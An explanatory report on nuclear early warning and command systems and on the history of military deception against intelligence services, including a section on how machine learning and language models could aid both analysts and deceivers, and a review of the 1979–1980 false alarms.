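# Machine learning and deception in nuclear early warning and intelligence analysis

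## How do states learn that a nuclear attack may be coming?

Nuclear early warning means detecting and assessing a possible nuclear attack before the weapons land. It gives leaders time to reach safety and bombers time to take off. In some countries it would also let leaders fire back before enemy warheads destroy their missiles on the ground. Warning can be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning means detecting an attack already under way, such as missiles in flight, mostly with satellites and radars. Strategic warning means assessing, hours to months ahead, that another state is preparing to attack, and it comes mostly from intelligence analysts.

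Both kinds reach leaders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and to give or withhold orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States alone has 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace how these systems accumulated over decades without an overall design. They also describe the "always/never" standard for NC3 as a whole, which requires that a president's order always get through and that no weapon ever go off without one.

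A warning system must avoid both false alarms, or reports of attacks that are not happening, and missed attacks, or real attacks it fails to report.

### From the launch to the president

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight. After that, the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. Satellites that watch for the heat of the burn are the first sensors to detect the missile. The American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and Cortino and Murphy put detection within minutes of liftoff. For China's satellites, Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, gives about 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile and three to four minutes for an alert to reach a command centre.

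Once a missile's engines stop, there is much less heat to detect, and large ground radars take over. They can't detect the warhead until it rises above their horizon, but they can then track it and predict where it will land. The main American stations are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland, and several of them cover the polar routes, the shortest way from Russia to North America. Coverage to the south is worse. Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice* that the United States shut down its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and that this left it more exposed to missiles from that direction.

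The Pentagon's own guide, the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), divides what happens next into four steps:

- Surveillance: the sensors detect an event and report it.
- Correlation: staff and computers combine the reports with each other and with intelligence.
- Warning: operators check the automated displays by talking to the sensor sites.
- Assessment: the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

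One officer ultimately judges how far to believe all this equipment. That judgement goes by emergency conference call to the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hays describes a series of increasingly serious calls. An early one is for testing the data, a "missile attack conference" follows if the signs of a launch grow stronger, and a last one is for overseeing the sending of any orders.

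The whole warning process has to fit within the missile's flight time. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. For missiles from submarines, which can fire from much closer, he gives "only minutes".

### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

Sensor operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never bring it to zero, according to a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction, which Hayes (2026; not the Hays cited above) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes detection as picking out a launch against background noise, such as the aurora and solar glare. A sensor set to report fainter signals will miss fewer launches but will also produce more false reports from sunlight.

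The right balance between speed and false alarms depends on the consequences of a mistake. Hayes found that regional commanders, who face short-range missiles with very short flight times, accept more false alarms in exchange for faster warning. If an alarm is false, some troops take cover unnecessarily. But warning of an attack on the United States has to be "unambiguous".

The main safeguard against false alarms is what the military calls dual phenomenology. Before telling leaders with confidence that an attack is under way, the warning system checks for agreement between what the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* calls "two independent information sources using different physical principles", usually an infrared satellite and a radar. Two infrared satellites could both mistake sunlight glinting off the same cloud for a rocket plume, but a radar does not respond to sunlight and would detect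 nothing there. The rule gives less protection against faults in the computers that combine and display the data, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

It is not entirely clear how strict the rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks that SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. The wording in the handbook is also loose, with the second source expected only to "help clarify" the situation. These accounts would be consistent if one sensor were enough to start the telephone calls and the second determined how much confidence the commander expressed, but this is a guess and should not be relied on.

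Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, because the radar data arrive after the satellite data. The rule works best for ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom (2026) note in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that cruise missiles and bombers give off weak heat and do not fly predictable arcs, so a satellite may be able to confirm little.

### Launching before the warheads land

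Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The argument for it is that an enemy knows where fixed silos are, so missiles left in them may not survive.

Hays describes three options for a state facing a nuclear attack. It can launch on tactical warning, once it has unambiguous confirmation of a large attack; launch under attack, after the first detonations; or ride out the attack and decide afterwards how to respond. US plans contain elements of all three, and the United States deliberately leaves other states unsure which it would choose.

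The first option leaves very little time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the satellites and links perform like the Chinese ones, a command centre gets its first warning three or four minutes into the flight. Staff then have to wait for the radar, check with the sensor sites and hold conference calls. Once the leader gives the order, it has to reach the crews, and the missiles have to clear their silos before the warheads land. The leader can use only the time that is left to decide, and there may be none if a submarine attacks from close to the coast. The leader also can't reverse the decision after launch, because commanders can recall bombers but not intercontinental missiles.

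Other policies allow much more time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, contrasts the "mere minutes" of launch on warning with scenarios in which leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. A state can wait if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

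### Which states have what

The United States has both satellites and radars, and is replacing the satellites. Cortino and Murphy count six SBIRS satellites, to be followed by four new ones and two more for the polar region. The first launch had slipped to 2026, and the polar pair is scheduled for 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service, a senior Air Force official called the new satellites a "bridge" to larger numbers in lower orbits. Larger numbers matter because a few big satellites make good targets. Canada and Britain also receive warning from the American system.

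Russia's network, like the American one, dates from the Cold War. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast systems that link hundreds of points on the ground, in the air and in space. India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised systems with command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable much of the system.

China's early warning system has changed the most. China now has infrared satellites and several large radars, and the Pentagon believes it wants them for an "early warning counterstrike", meaning launch on warning. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports the Pentagon's estimate that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the capability and training for it through the rest of the decade,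 The Washington Times (2025) reported.

China therefore has the equipment for a two-sensor rule, but Richter and Tom doubt that it has adopted one. They cite Chinese technical papers aimed at speed and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is happening. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. But a single fused result can hide whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile, or whether one detected it strongly and the other hardly at all, so it no longer provides two independent checks.

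Richter and Tom infer this from journals, and they admit that nobody outside China can be very sure of its procedures. They also name evidence that would count against their inference, such as the use of a separate algorithm to assess each type of sensor.

### Warning before anything has been launched

Strategic warning relies on different evidence, which analysts piece together over days or months. Satellite photographs may show mobile launchers leaving their garrisons. Intercepted messages may show a change in alert level, a human source may report an unusual meeting, and newspapers and speeches may show a government preparing its public for war.

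Sources use the term "strategic warning" inconsistently. The Strategic Command instruction defines it as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", received from minutes to days or longer beforehand. Hayes objects that this definition combines two kinds of warning with quite different timescales. Saltini and colleagues use the term for the satellites and radars themselves. The useful distinction is between warning of preparations for an attack and warning of missiles already in the air.

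A missile launch is a physical event, and within half an hour everyone will know whether it happened. An intention to attack is harder to establish, because states move launchers out of their garrisons for exercises, as a bluff or out of fear of being attacked, as well as for war. A mistaken strategic warning may also never be discovered, because if a government puts its forces on alert and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or the alert may have deterred the enemy.

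The command centre combines the two kinds of warning. Intelligence enters the American process at the correlation step and can corroborate the sensor data at the warning step. Hays illustrates this with an imagined crisis in which diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and intruders are inside NATO's military networks. American satellites then detect ambiguous heat signatures, and the whole NC3 system moves to its most sensitive posture, although nobody has launched anything. On a quiet day, the duty staff might well attribute the same signatures to an exercise or to sunlight.

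Officers would be right, up to a point, to interpret the same flash differently on a calm day and a tense one. If an attack was already more likely, the flash is more likely to be a missile. But political tension cannot replace a second sensor, because it gives no direct information about whether this particular flash is a missile and only changes how ready officers are to believe that it is. An opponent or third party who can distort officers' view of the political situation can therefore change how they interpret an alarm without tampering with a satellite.

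### Machine learning, for the reader and for the deceiver

Machine learning, software that works out its own rules from examples, is attractive because satellites, radars and intelligence services collect more data than people can read in time. Much of the machine learning that matters for warning is classification. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to assign new data to categories such as "missile launch" or "not a launch". It can go badly wrong on things that its training data did not include. A classifier usually also gives a confidence score, a number for how strongly the input fits the category. The chance that an attack is under way also depends on how rare attacks are, so a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98 per cent chance of attack.

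A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft reports. It is better suited to helping intelligence analysts than to detecting missiles on radar.

Analysts disagree about how far any of this has entered NC3. Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way, partly because Strategic Command had called AI central to modernising NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is about which systems count as NC3. Shanahan worries about tools just outside it, such as image classifiers and LLMs used in ordinary intelligence work, whose output could shape a nuclear decision without the leader knowing that a machine was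 involved.

These methods are also "dual use". The phrase normally refers to technology with both civilian and military applications, but in warning and intelligence it means that one method can serve both the people who read the data and the people who want to deceive them. A classifier that finds missile launchers in photographs can also show the builder of a decoy whether it passes for a launcher. An LLM that can summarize large numbers of reports can also write false ones at the same scale. Shanahan expects opponents to try such deception, with forged audio or video of leaders in a crisis and tailored disinformation aimed at the indicators that strategic warning relies on.

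## How have states deceived each other's intelligence services?

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. The study, which the CIA supported, counts a deception as successful only if the target believes something false and acts on that belief, and the deceiver gains from the action. This standard is stricter than the one used in histories, which often count a deception as successful once the target believes it.

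Barton Whaley, an American scholar who counted and compared wartime deceptions, divided deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) cites his view that there are only three ways to hide anything. A state can mask a thing to blend into its surroundings, repackage it as something else, or dazzle observers with so much confusing detail that they can't pick it out. Showing what is false can range from building a dummy tank to inventing an army.

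A deceiver needs channels, which are the target's sources of information, such as reconnaissance satellites, intercepted radio, diplomats, spies and newspapers. A false signal may arrive garbled, or the target may miss it, misread it or dismiss it. So the deceiver also wants feedback, preferably from secretly reading the target's messages.

Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception. One kind, misleading deception, makes the target confident of a particular false conclusion. Germany's cover for its invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 is an extreme example. Germany could not hide the troops massing on the border, so it passed them off as part of its preparations against Britain. It also encouraged a rumour that Hitler would send an ultimatum before attacking. Stalin was "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", as Whaley put it, and waited for the ultimatum.

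Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unable to choose among several conclusions. Before landing in Sicily in 1943, the Allies threatened other places around the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone an invasion. German officers later described confusion about both the place and the date.

Misleading a target gives a larger advantage than confusing it, but is harder because prudent commanders keep some forces back in case they are wrong. Many attempts to mislead a target therefore only confuse it. This can still be useful, because the target may lose time waiting for better information or spread its forces thin trying to cover every possibility. The US Army was still teaching both kinds of deception in 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* quotes the Army's manual, which lists delay or even "operational paralysis" as expected effects of ambiguity.

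### Why trained analysts fall for it

Intelligence analysts know that opponents lie to them, but knowing this helps surprisingly little. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used the psychology of judgement to explain why, and concluded that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing its mind. Analysts form an impression early, when the evidence is thin. Later evidence arrives in small pieces, none of them enough to overturn that impression, so analysts fit each one into it. Few people have the time to reconsider all the evidence together. Once an analyst has put a view in writing, the whole organisation has a stake in it.

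The effect can be very strong. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of its German double agents to make the others look more reliable. The Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he misbehaved. NATO has since made the principle a rule for its planners, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025).

A deceiver can change a target's mind, but it takes a shock. Sicily was such an obvious place to land in 1943 that the Allies had to persuade Germany to expect a landing elsewhere. In Operation Mincemeat, they let a corpse wash ashore with the papers of an invented British courier and letters that pointed to a different target. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on the letters and changed his orders. Daniel and Herbig connect this with experiments in which people changed their minds most readily when they received a lot of contrary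 information at once.

People tend to follow their existing beliefs when they feel no need to decide, and also when they must decide in a great hurry, as when an officer has a few minutes to judge a missile alarm. Only people under moderate pressure, with enough time to think, look seriously at evidence against their view.

Several of Heuer's other findings bear on warning:

- People treat a source as either good or bad. If a report is 80 per cent likely to be true and they accept it, they go on to reason as if it were certain. A conclusion that needs three such reports to be true, each independent of the others, has only about a 51 per cent chance of being right.
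- People overlook missing information. In one experiment, experts with an incomplete diagram of what could go wrong in a system failed to notice the gaps.
- Impressions outlive their evidence. Experimenters told people, at random, that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The belief persisted even after the experimenters admitted that they had made the scores up.

Heuer also expects watch office staff to overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for, because they have rehearsed it so often. That makes them hard to lull with reassuring signals, but an opponent can wear them down with repeated false alerts, so that they remember being wrong recently. Sensor operators can similarly get used to gradual changes. Before two German warships ran through the English Channel in February 1942, Germany had increased its jamming of British coastal radar so gradually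 that the operators did not realise the radar had become almost useless.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Heuer repeated several experiments informally with working analysts and got similar results, but he concedes that it is hard to prove that a particular bias was the main cause of any one historical mistake.

### What a sign is worth if an opponent can fake it

Suppose an analyst is judging whether another state is preparing to attack. An indicator, such as launchers leaving their garrison, appears with probability 0.8 if the state is preparing to attack and 0.1 if it is not, so it is eight times as likely in the first case. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the analyst multiplies the earlier odds by eight. Even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

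Now suppose the opponent fakes the indicator 60 per cent of the time when A is false. In the other 40 per cent it still turns up by chance one time in ten, so its total probability when A is false is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.64, or 1.25, and the analyst should give A a probability of only 56 per cent, even though the photograph of the launchers is the same.

A second indicator with the same probabilities would normally take the odds to 64 to 1, but it adds almost nothing if one opponent fakes both together. Hiding similarly makes the absence of evidence less informative. Seeing no launchers on the road is much less reassuring if the opponent is good at concealing them.

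| What the analyst sees, starting from even odds | What the opponent does | Belief in A if unaware of this | Belief warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | Fakes it 60% of the time when A is false | 89% | 56% |
| Two indicators | Fakes both together 60% of the time when A is false | 98% | 51% |
| No indicator | When A is true, hides three-quarters of the indicators that would have shown | 18% | 47% |

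How much an analyst should discount a sign depends on how easily the opponent can fake it. If the opponent could fake it only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because doing so would require moving several real divisions, a single sign would still justify 85 per cent confidence in A. If the opponent faked it more than about 78 per cent of the time, seeing it would count slightly against A.

Nobody knows how often an opponent fakes evidence, so an analyst has to guess from the opponent's habits and abilities. Depending on that guess, the analyst's conclusion can be anything from nearly certain to only as likely as not.

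### Fortitude, 1944

Operation Fortitude South was meant to convince Germany that the main Allied invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and that the Normandy landings were only a preliminary. It was part of Bodyguard, a wider deception plan that also threatened Norway, southern France and the Balkans to keep German troops away from the Channel.

The deception exploited Germany's reasonable belief that the Allies would land at Calais, which is opposite Dover at the narrowest point of the Channel. But Germany also had to believe that the Allies were strong enough to land twice. The Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for the crossing, and the deceivers invented roughly as many more, including an army group in south-east England under General George Patton.

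Britain fed this story through several channels:

- **Spies.** British intelligence had caught every German agent in Britain and turned many of them. The best known was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard with the code name Garbo, who according to English Heritage claimed to get his reports from a network of sub-agents. The sub-agents did not exist.
- **Radio.** Signallers sent false traffic for the invented army. Some worked from tunnels under Dover Castle, as English Heritage's *D-Day’s Bodyguard* describes. There were also real Canadian troops in Kent, which gave the story some truth.
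- **Things to see.** There were dummy vehicles, with real ones driving about to make the tracks. Patton gave speeches around the region and once, by Dyck's account, shouted across a London hotel lobby that he would see another general in the Pas-de-Calais.

The Allies could check whether the deception was working because Britain was reading enciphered German radio messages, a source called Ultra. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, Ultra showed that there were no undetected German agents in Britain who might contradict the story. The Allies were also reading the telegrams of the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. In late May he reported that Hitler believed the Allies had about 80 divisions in England and expected the main attack across the Strait of Dover.

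The deception continued to work after the landings of 6 June. In a message reproduced in Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard*, a German intelligence officer told Garbo the next day that his work had left the high command "completely forewarned and prepared". In his most important report, sent on 9 June, Garbo claimed that Patton's army had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion before the real assault on Calais, according to *Operation Fortitude* on the website Agent Garbo. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* reports that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in meetings with the head of the armed forces staff. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for about six weeks.

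An Allied deception planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy won't act on a single source and will want at least one other to confirm it. German intelligence had that confirmation because its spies' reports matched its radio intercepts, but the same British planners were supplying both (second row of the table). The American two-sensor rule for missile warning has the same weakness, since it is a good check only if one opponent cannot feed false signals to both sensors.

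Fortitude's contribution to the victory is hard to measure. Roger Hesketh, who helped run it, compared the temptation to claim credit with Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and admired the dust it thought it was raising. German generals kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg rather than concentrating them all at Calais. Daniel and Herbig place the outcome about three-quarters of the way from pure confusion to pure misdirection.

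### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

Most wartime deceivers want to hide their strength or plans. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union instead wanted to look stronger than it was, because the United States had many more bombers within reach of Soviet cities.

By the usual account, ten of the new Bison heavy bombers flew over an air show near Moscow in July 1955, turned out of sight and came back with eight more, so that Western observers counted 28. American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union was building bombers quickly and projected that it would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the "bomber gap". American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the projections required.

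The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. During the "missile gap" scare that followed, some American estimates allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by about 1962. In *Deception*, a 1972 talk, the American warning specialists Davis and Grabo observed that Moscow had tried "gross deception" about its strategic forces when it knew that the United States could not check.

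Satellite photographs ended this deception. The American Corona programme returned its first film in August 1960 and soon photographed areas that the U-2 had never reached. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high. The next month, a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead.

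Khrushchev could see that the bluff was working without a secret source, because American politicians and newspapers argued about the gap in public. But some of those Americans had their own reasons to believe in it. The Air Force wanted more bombers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The bluff did badly if judged by what Khrushchev gained. It brought him a few years of prestige but helped bring about a very large American missile programme.

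### Missiles for Cuba, 1962

Once the bluff had failed, the Soviet Union was visibly behind. Historians give this as one reason Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of much of the United States. The plan depended on getting them there before the US government noticed.

The Soviets named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia, and gave some units skis and winter clothing so that their own soldiers expected the Arctic. Ships' captains learned their destination at sea, and the troops stayed below deck in the heat, with farm machinery on the deck above. Diplomats and private go-betweens assured the Kennedy administration that Cuba was receiving only defensive weapons, and the Soviet news agency published the same assurance on 11 September. Davis and Grabo call the secrecy a masterpiece, with no specific leaks about the plans or cargoes.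 They also think the scheme was fairly simple, consisting of false statements and tight security with little of the active military trickery seen in Fortitude.

The Soviet deception about missiles in Cuba worked for a while because it fitted what American analysts believed. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had never placed nuclear missiles outside its own territory, and a national estimate of 19 September judged that doing so in Cuba would not fit Soviet practice. Davis and Grabo add that Moscow told direct lies to American presidents so rarely that its denials carried some weight. Refugees did report missiles in Cuba, but similar reports had begun before any missiles arrived, and analysts had learned to discount them. Nobody seems to have planned this cry-wolf effect. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was an exception. He reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles on the island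 must be there to protect something important.

Moscow could tell from Kennedy's public statements whether its deception was working. On 4 September he said there was no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba. His officials worried that the new air defences would shoot down a U-2, so they restricted the flights. For more than a month, none photographed the interior of western Cuba. A U-2 did so on 14 October. The crews had barely camouflaged the launch sites, and analysts recognised the layout from sites in the Soviet Union.

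On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy again that the Soviet weapons in Cuba were defensive. Kennedy had known about the missiles for two days but did not reveal it. Gromyko cabled home that the situation was completely satisfactory. Daniel and Herbig call this entrapment, in which a target who discovers the deception can use the deceiver's own feedback to send false signals back.

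Moscow had to withdraw the missiles, although it got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Perhaps the most dangerous part of the deception outlasted the crisis. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island when there were about 42,000, and it did not know that they had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade, not knowing about the weapons that might have deterred them.

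### Egypt's exercises, 1973

A military exercise is good cover for an attack because both involve moving troops and ammunition towards a border. The Soviet Union used exercises to cover its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Many American analysts simply repeated the Soviet announcements of these exercises, because earlier announcements had always been accurate. Davis and Grabo found that some reviews of the affair still described the "exercises" as real after the invasion.

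Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israel in October 1973 as routine exercises. It called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year, and held repeated manoeuvres beside the Suez Canal, on the edge of Israeli-occupied Sinai. It announced another exercise for the first week of October. On 4 October it said that some reservists were going home, and newspapers reported that officers could apply to go on pilgrimage to Mecca. On the morning of the attack, soldiers lounged by the canal without helmets.

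These signals reinforced a belief known in Israel as "the concept". Under this belief, Egypt would not fight until it had the aircraft or missiles to deal with Israel's air force, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief was based on good secret intelligence that had gone out of date. In late 1972, President Anwar Sadat had decided on a limited war in which his troops would stay under the cover of ground-based anti-aircraft missiles.

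An earlier alarm had also made the concept seem more reliable than it was. In the spring of 1973, signs of war led Israel to mobilise some forces at considerable expense, while the head of military intelligence insisted that war was unlikely. No war came, and his reputation grew. Sadat later said this scare was part of the deception, but he may really have considered attacking in May and put it off; either way, it had the same effect on Israel.

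Egypt had nothing like Ultra, but it could observe whether Israel was calling up its reserves. The reserves make up most of the Israeli army, and no government could mobilise them quietly. Israel did not call them up until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack.

Israel had received plenty of warning. King Hussein of Jordan had warned it in person in late September, Soviet advisers' families had started leaving Egypt and Syria, and the night before the attack a well-placed Egyptian source told Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would begin the next day. When Egypt attacked, fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers were holding the forts along the canal, and tens of thousands of Egyptians had crossed by the next morning. Israel recovered and crossed the canal itself, but more than 2,500 Israelis were killed, and Egypt later regained Sinai through negotiation.

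Daniel and Herbig ask whether Israel would have been just as confident without any deception, but nobody can answer that. American analysts, who had no "concept" of their own to defend, did not do much better. Heuer cites a secret review that found they had compared each day's reports with the previous day's, in "assembly line fashion", and never weighed all the evidence together.

Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including the one in 1973, and found that in every case general assumptions about the enemy's intentions had outweighed specific signs of preparation. He recommended giving more weight to the signs. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi looked only at cases that ended in an attack, and not at the occasions when analysts had been right to dismiss alarming signs as a bluff or an exercise. Following Ben-Zvi's advice would produce more false alarms.

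### India's nuclear tests, 1998

India's deception consisted mostly of hiding, mainly from a satellite. It had a precedent in India's assurances to the United States, before it first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, that its nuclear research was peaceful. Daniel and Herbig cite American acceptance of these assurances as a case of officials seeing what they wished to see.

In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for another nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials some of the evidence, and the government called the test off. This intelligence success also taught the Indians what American analysts looked for.

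After India's new government decided to test nuclear weapons in the spring of 1998, army engineers worked at the test site mostly at night, and by day it looked much as it always had. The scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms. Indian officials gave American visitors the impression that India would not test before a long review of defence policy.

The visitors were ready to believe it. The Bharatiya Janata Party had promised nuclear weapons in its election manifesto, but American officials expected it to hold back for fear of economic sanctions, as earlier governments had. The best sign that the concealment was working was probably that nobody came to present evidence, as the ambassador had in 1995.

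India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May, and Washington learned of the first explosions from the Indian prime minister's announcement. According to American press reports, a satellite had photographed signs of the final preparations hours earlier, but the analysts were not on alert and did not look at the pictures in time. A review under Admiral David Jeremiah put much of the blame on the assumption that Indian politicians would think as Americans would in their place. India avoided the pressure that had stopped it from testing in 1995, but it still faced sanctions, and Pakistan carried out its own tests within three weeks.

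American analysts treated the lack of visible activity at India's nuclear test site as good evidence that no test was coming, even though they had told India two years earlier how to hide such activity.

### How often does deception work?

Whaley's figures come closest to measuring how well deception works. In one set of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, cited by Heuer, deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone tried it. It played on the target's existing beliefs in 79 per cent. Secrecy was never perfect, and every target had at least some warning.

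The introduction to Davis and Grabo's talk gives results from a larger set of 168 battles. The attacker lost one of 50 battles with intense surprise and 30 of 50 without initial surprise. Deception was a main or significant cause of 82 per cent of the strategic surprises, while the attacker's secrecy alone could account for only four out of 61.

These numbers probably overstate how effective deception is. The 82 per cent figure is the share of surprises that involved deception, not the share of deceptions that produced surprise. Deceptions that nobody noticed may have left no trace for historians to count. Heuer makes a similar point about memory, since successful deceptions make good stories and operations without deception do not. It is also hard to tell how much deception contributed, because the side that chooses when to attack has many advantages besides the time to plan a deception.

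Many attempts at deception have failed. In Operation Cockade, in 1943, the Allies pretended they would invade France that September, hoping to draw the German air force into battles where it would suffer heavy losses and to keep German troops in the west. The aircraft did not come, and German divisions kept leaving for the Russian front. German intelligence had correctly judged that the forces in Britain were too small for an invasion, so the planners of Fortitude took great trouble to invent extra ones. A year before Cockade, the cover story for the Allied landings in North Africa had worked only where it was close to the truth. The Allies passed off the build-up at Gibraltar as help for Malta, but their supposed threats to Norway and northern France convinced nobody.

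In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, as dismissing deception as a last resort for commanders who had run out of better options. His main argument in *On War* is that a convincing sham takes a lot of time and effort, and that troops used for show may be unavailable when the real fighting starts.

Scholars disagree about whether a failed deception does any further harm. Daniel and Herbig think a deceiver whose signals go unnoticed is probably no worse off, while Geist and Blumenthal say that a deception the enemy sees through is "worse than useless". Both can be right, because an enemy learns nothing from a false signal it misses, but if it recognises the signal as false, it may work out what the signal was meant to protect.

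Clausewitz's objection that deception uses up resources is weaker when the deception needs few of them. To prepare for its August 2024 attack on the Russian region of Kursk, Ukraine relied heavily on secrecy and on talk of its own weakness. Only a few senior officers knew the plan, units moved up under the pretext of training, and Ukraine encouraged the belief that it could not attack before 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) presents this as evidence that surprise is still possible under constant observation by drones, because an observer can see troops without knowing their purpose.

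Fear of deception can also lead analysts to reject real evidence. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack fell into enemy hands beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fake, and dismissed as fakes four of the five that were real. Ten cases are few, but the pattern is what one would expect from Heuer's work on psychology. Suspicious analysts have to throw out some evidence, and usually choose whatever does not fit their existing view. Almost any fact can also fit a theory of deception, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. In November 1977, four years after the surprise on the canal, Israeli military intelligence judged that Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for another attack, when in fact he came to make peace.

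Deliberate ambiguity can also work too well and ruin the deceiver. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons by the early 1990s, but Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors and left other countries guessing about what remained. The United States took his behaviour as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded. American investigators concluded in 2004 that he had kept up the ambiguity largely to deter Iran.

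## What did earlier computer warning systems get wrong?

Warning systems have also misled their operators with no enemy involved. The best records are American, because a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led two senators to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) records 3,703 routine conference calls over eighteen months, about seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none reached the level that brings in the president.

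The four incidents had different causes. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In November a computer displayed a simulated attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. The June incident was caused by a failed computer chip.

None of these roughly 3,850 calls concerned a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time, so the correct dismissals are weak evidence of how well these officers would have recognised a real attack.

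### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed the Soviet Union firing hundreds of missiles (UPI, 2019). Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

According to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it. Its commander never established whether human or machine error was the cause, and engineers could not reproduce the error. The military then spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981),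 a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

According to most accounts, the doubt lasted about six minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and NORAD officers later told Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably a false alarm.

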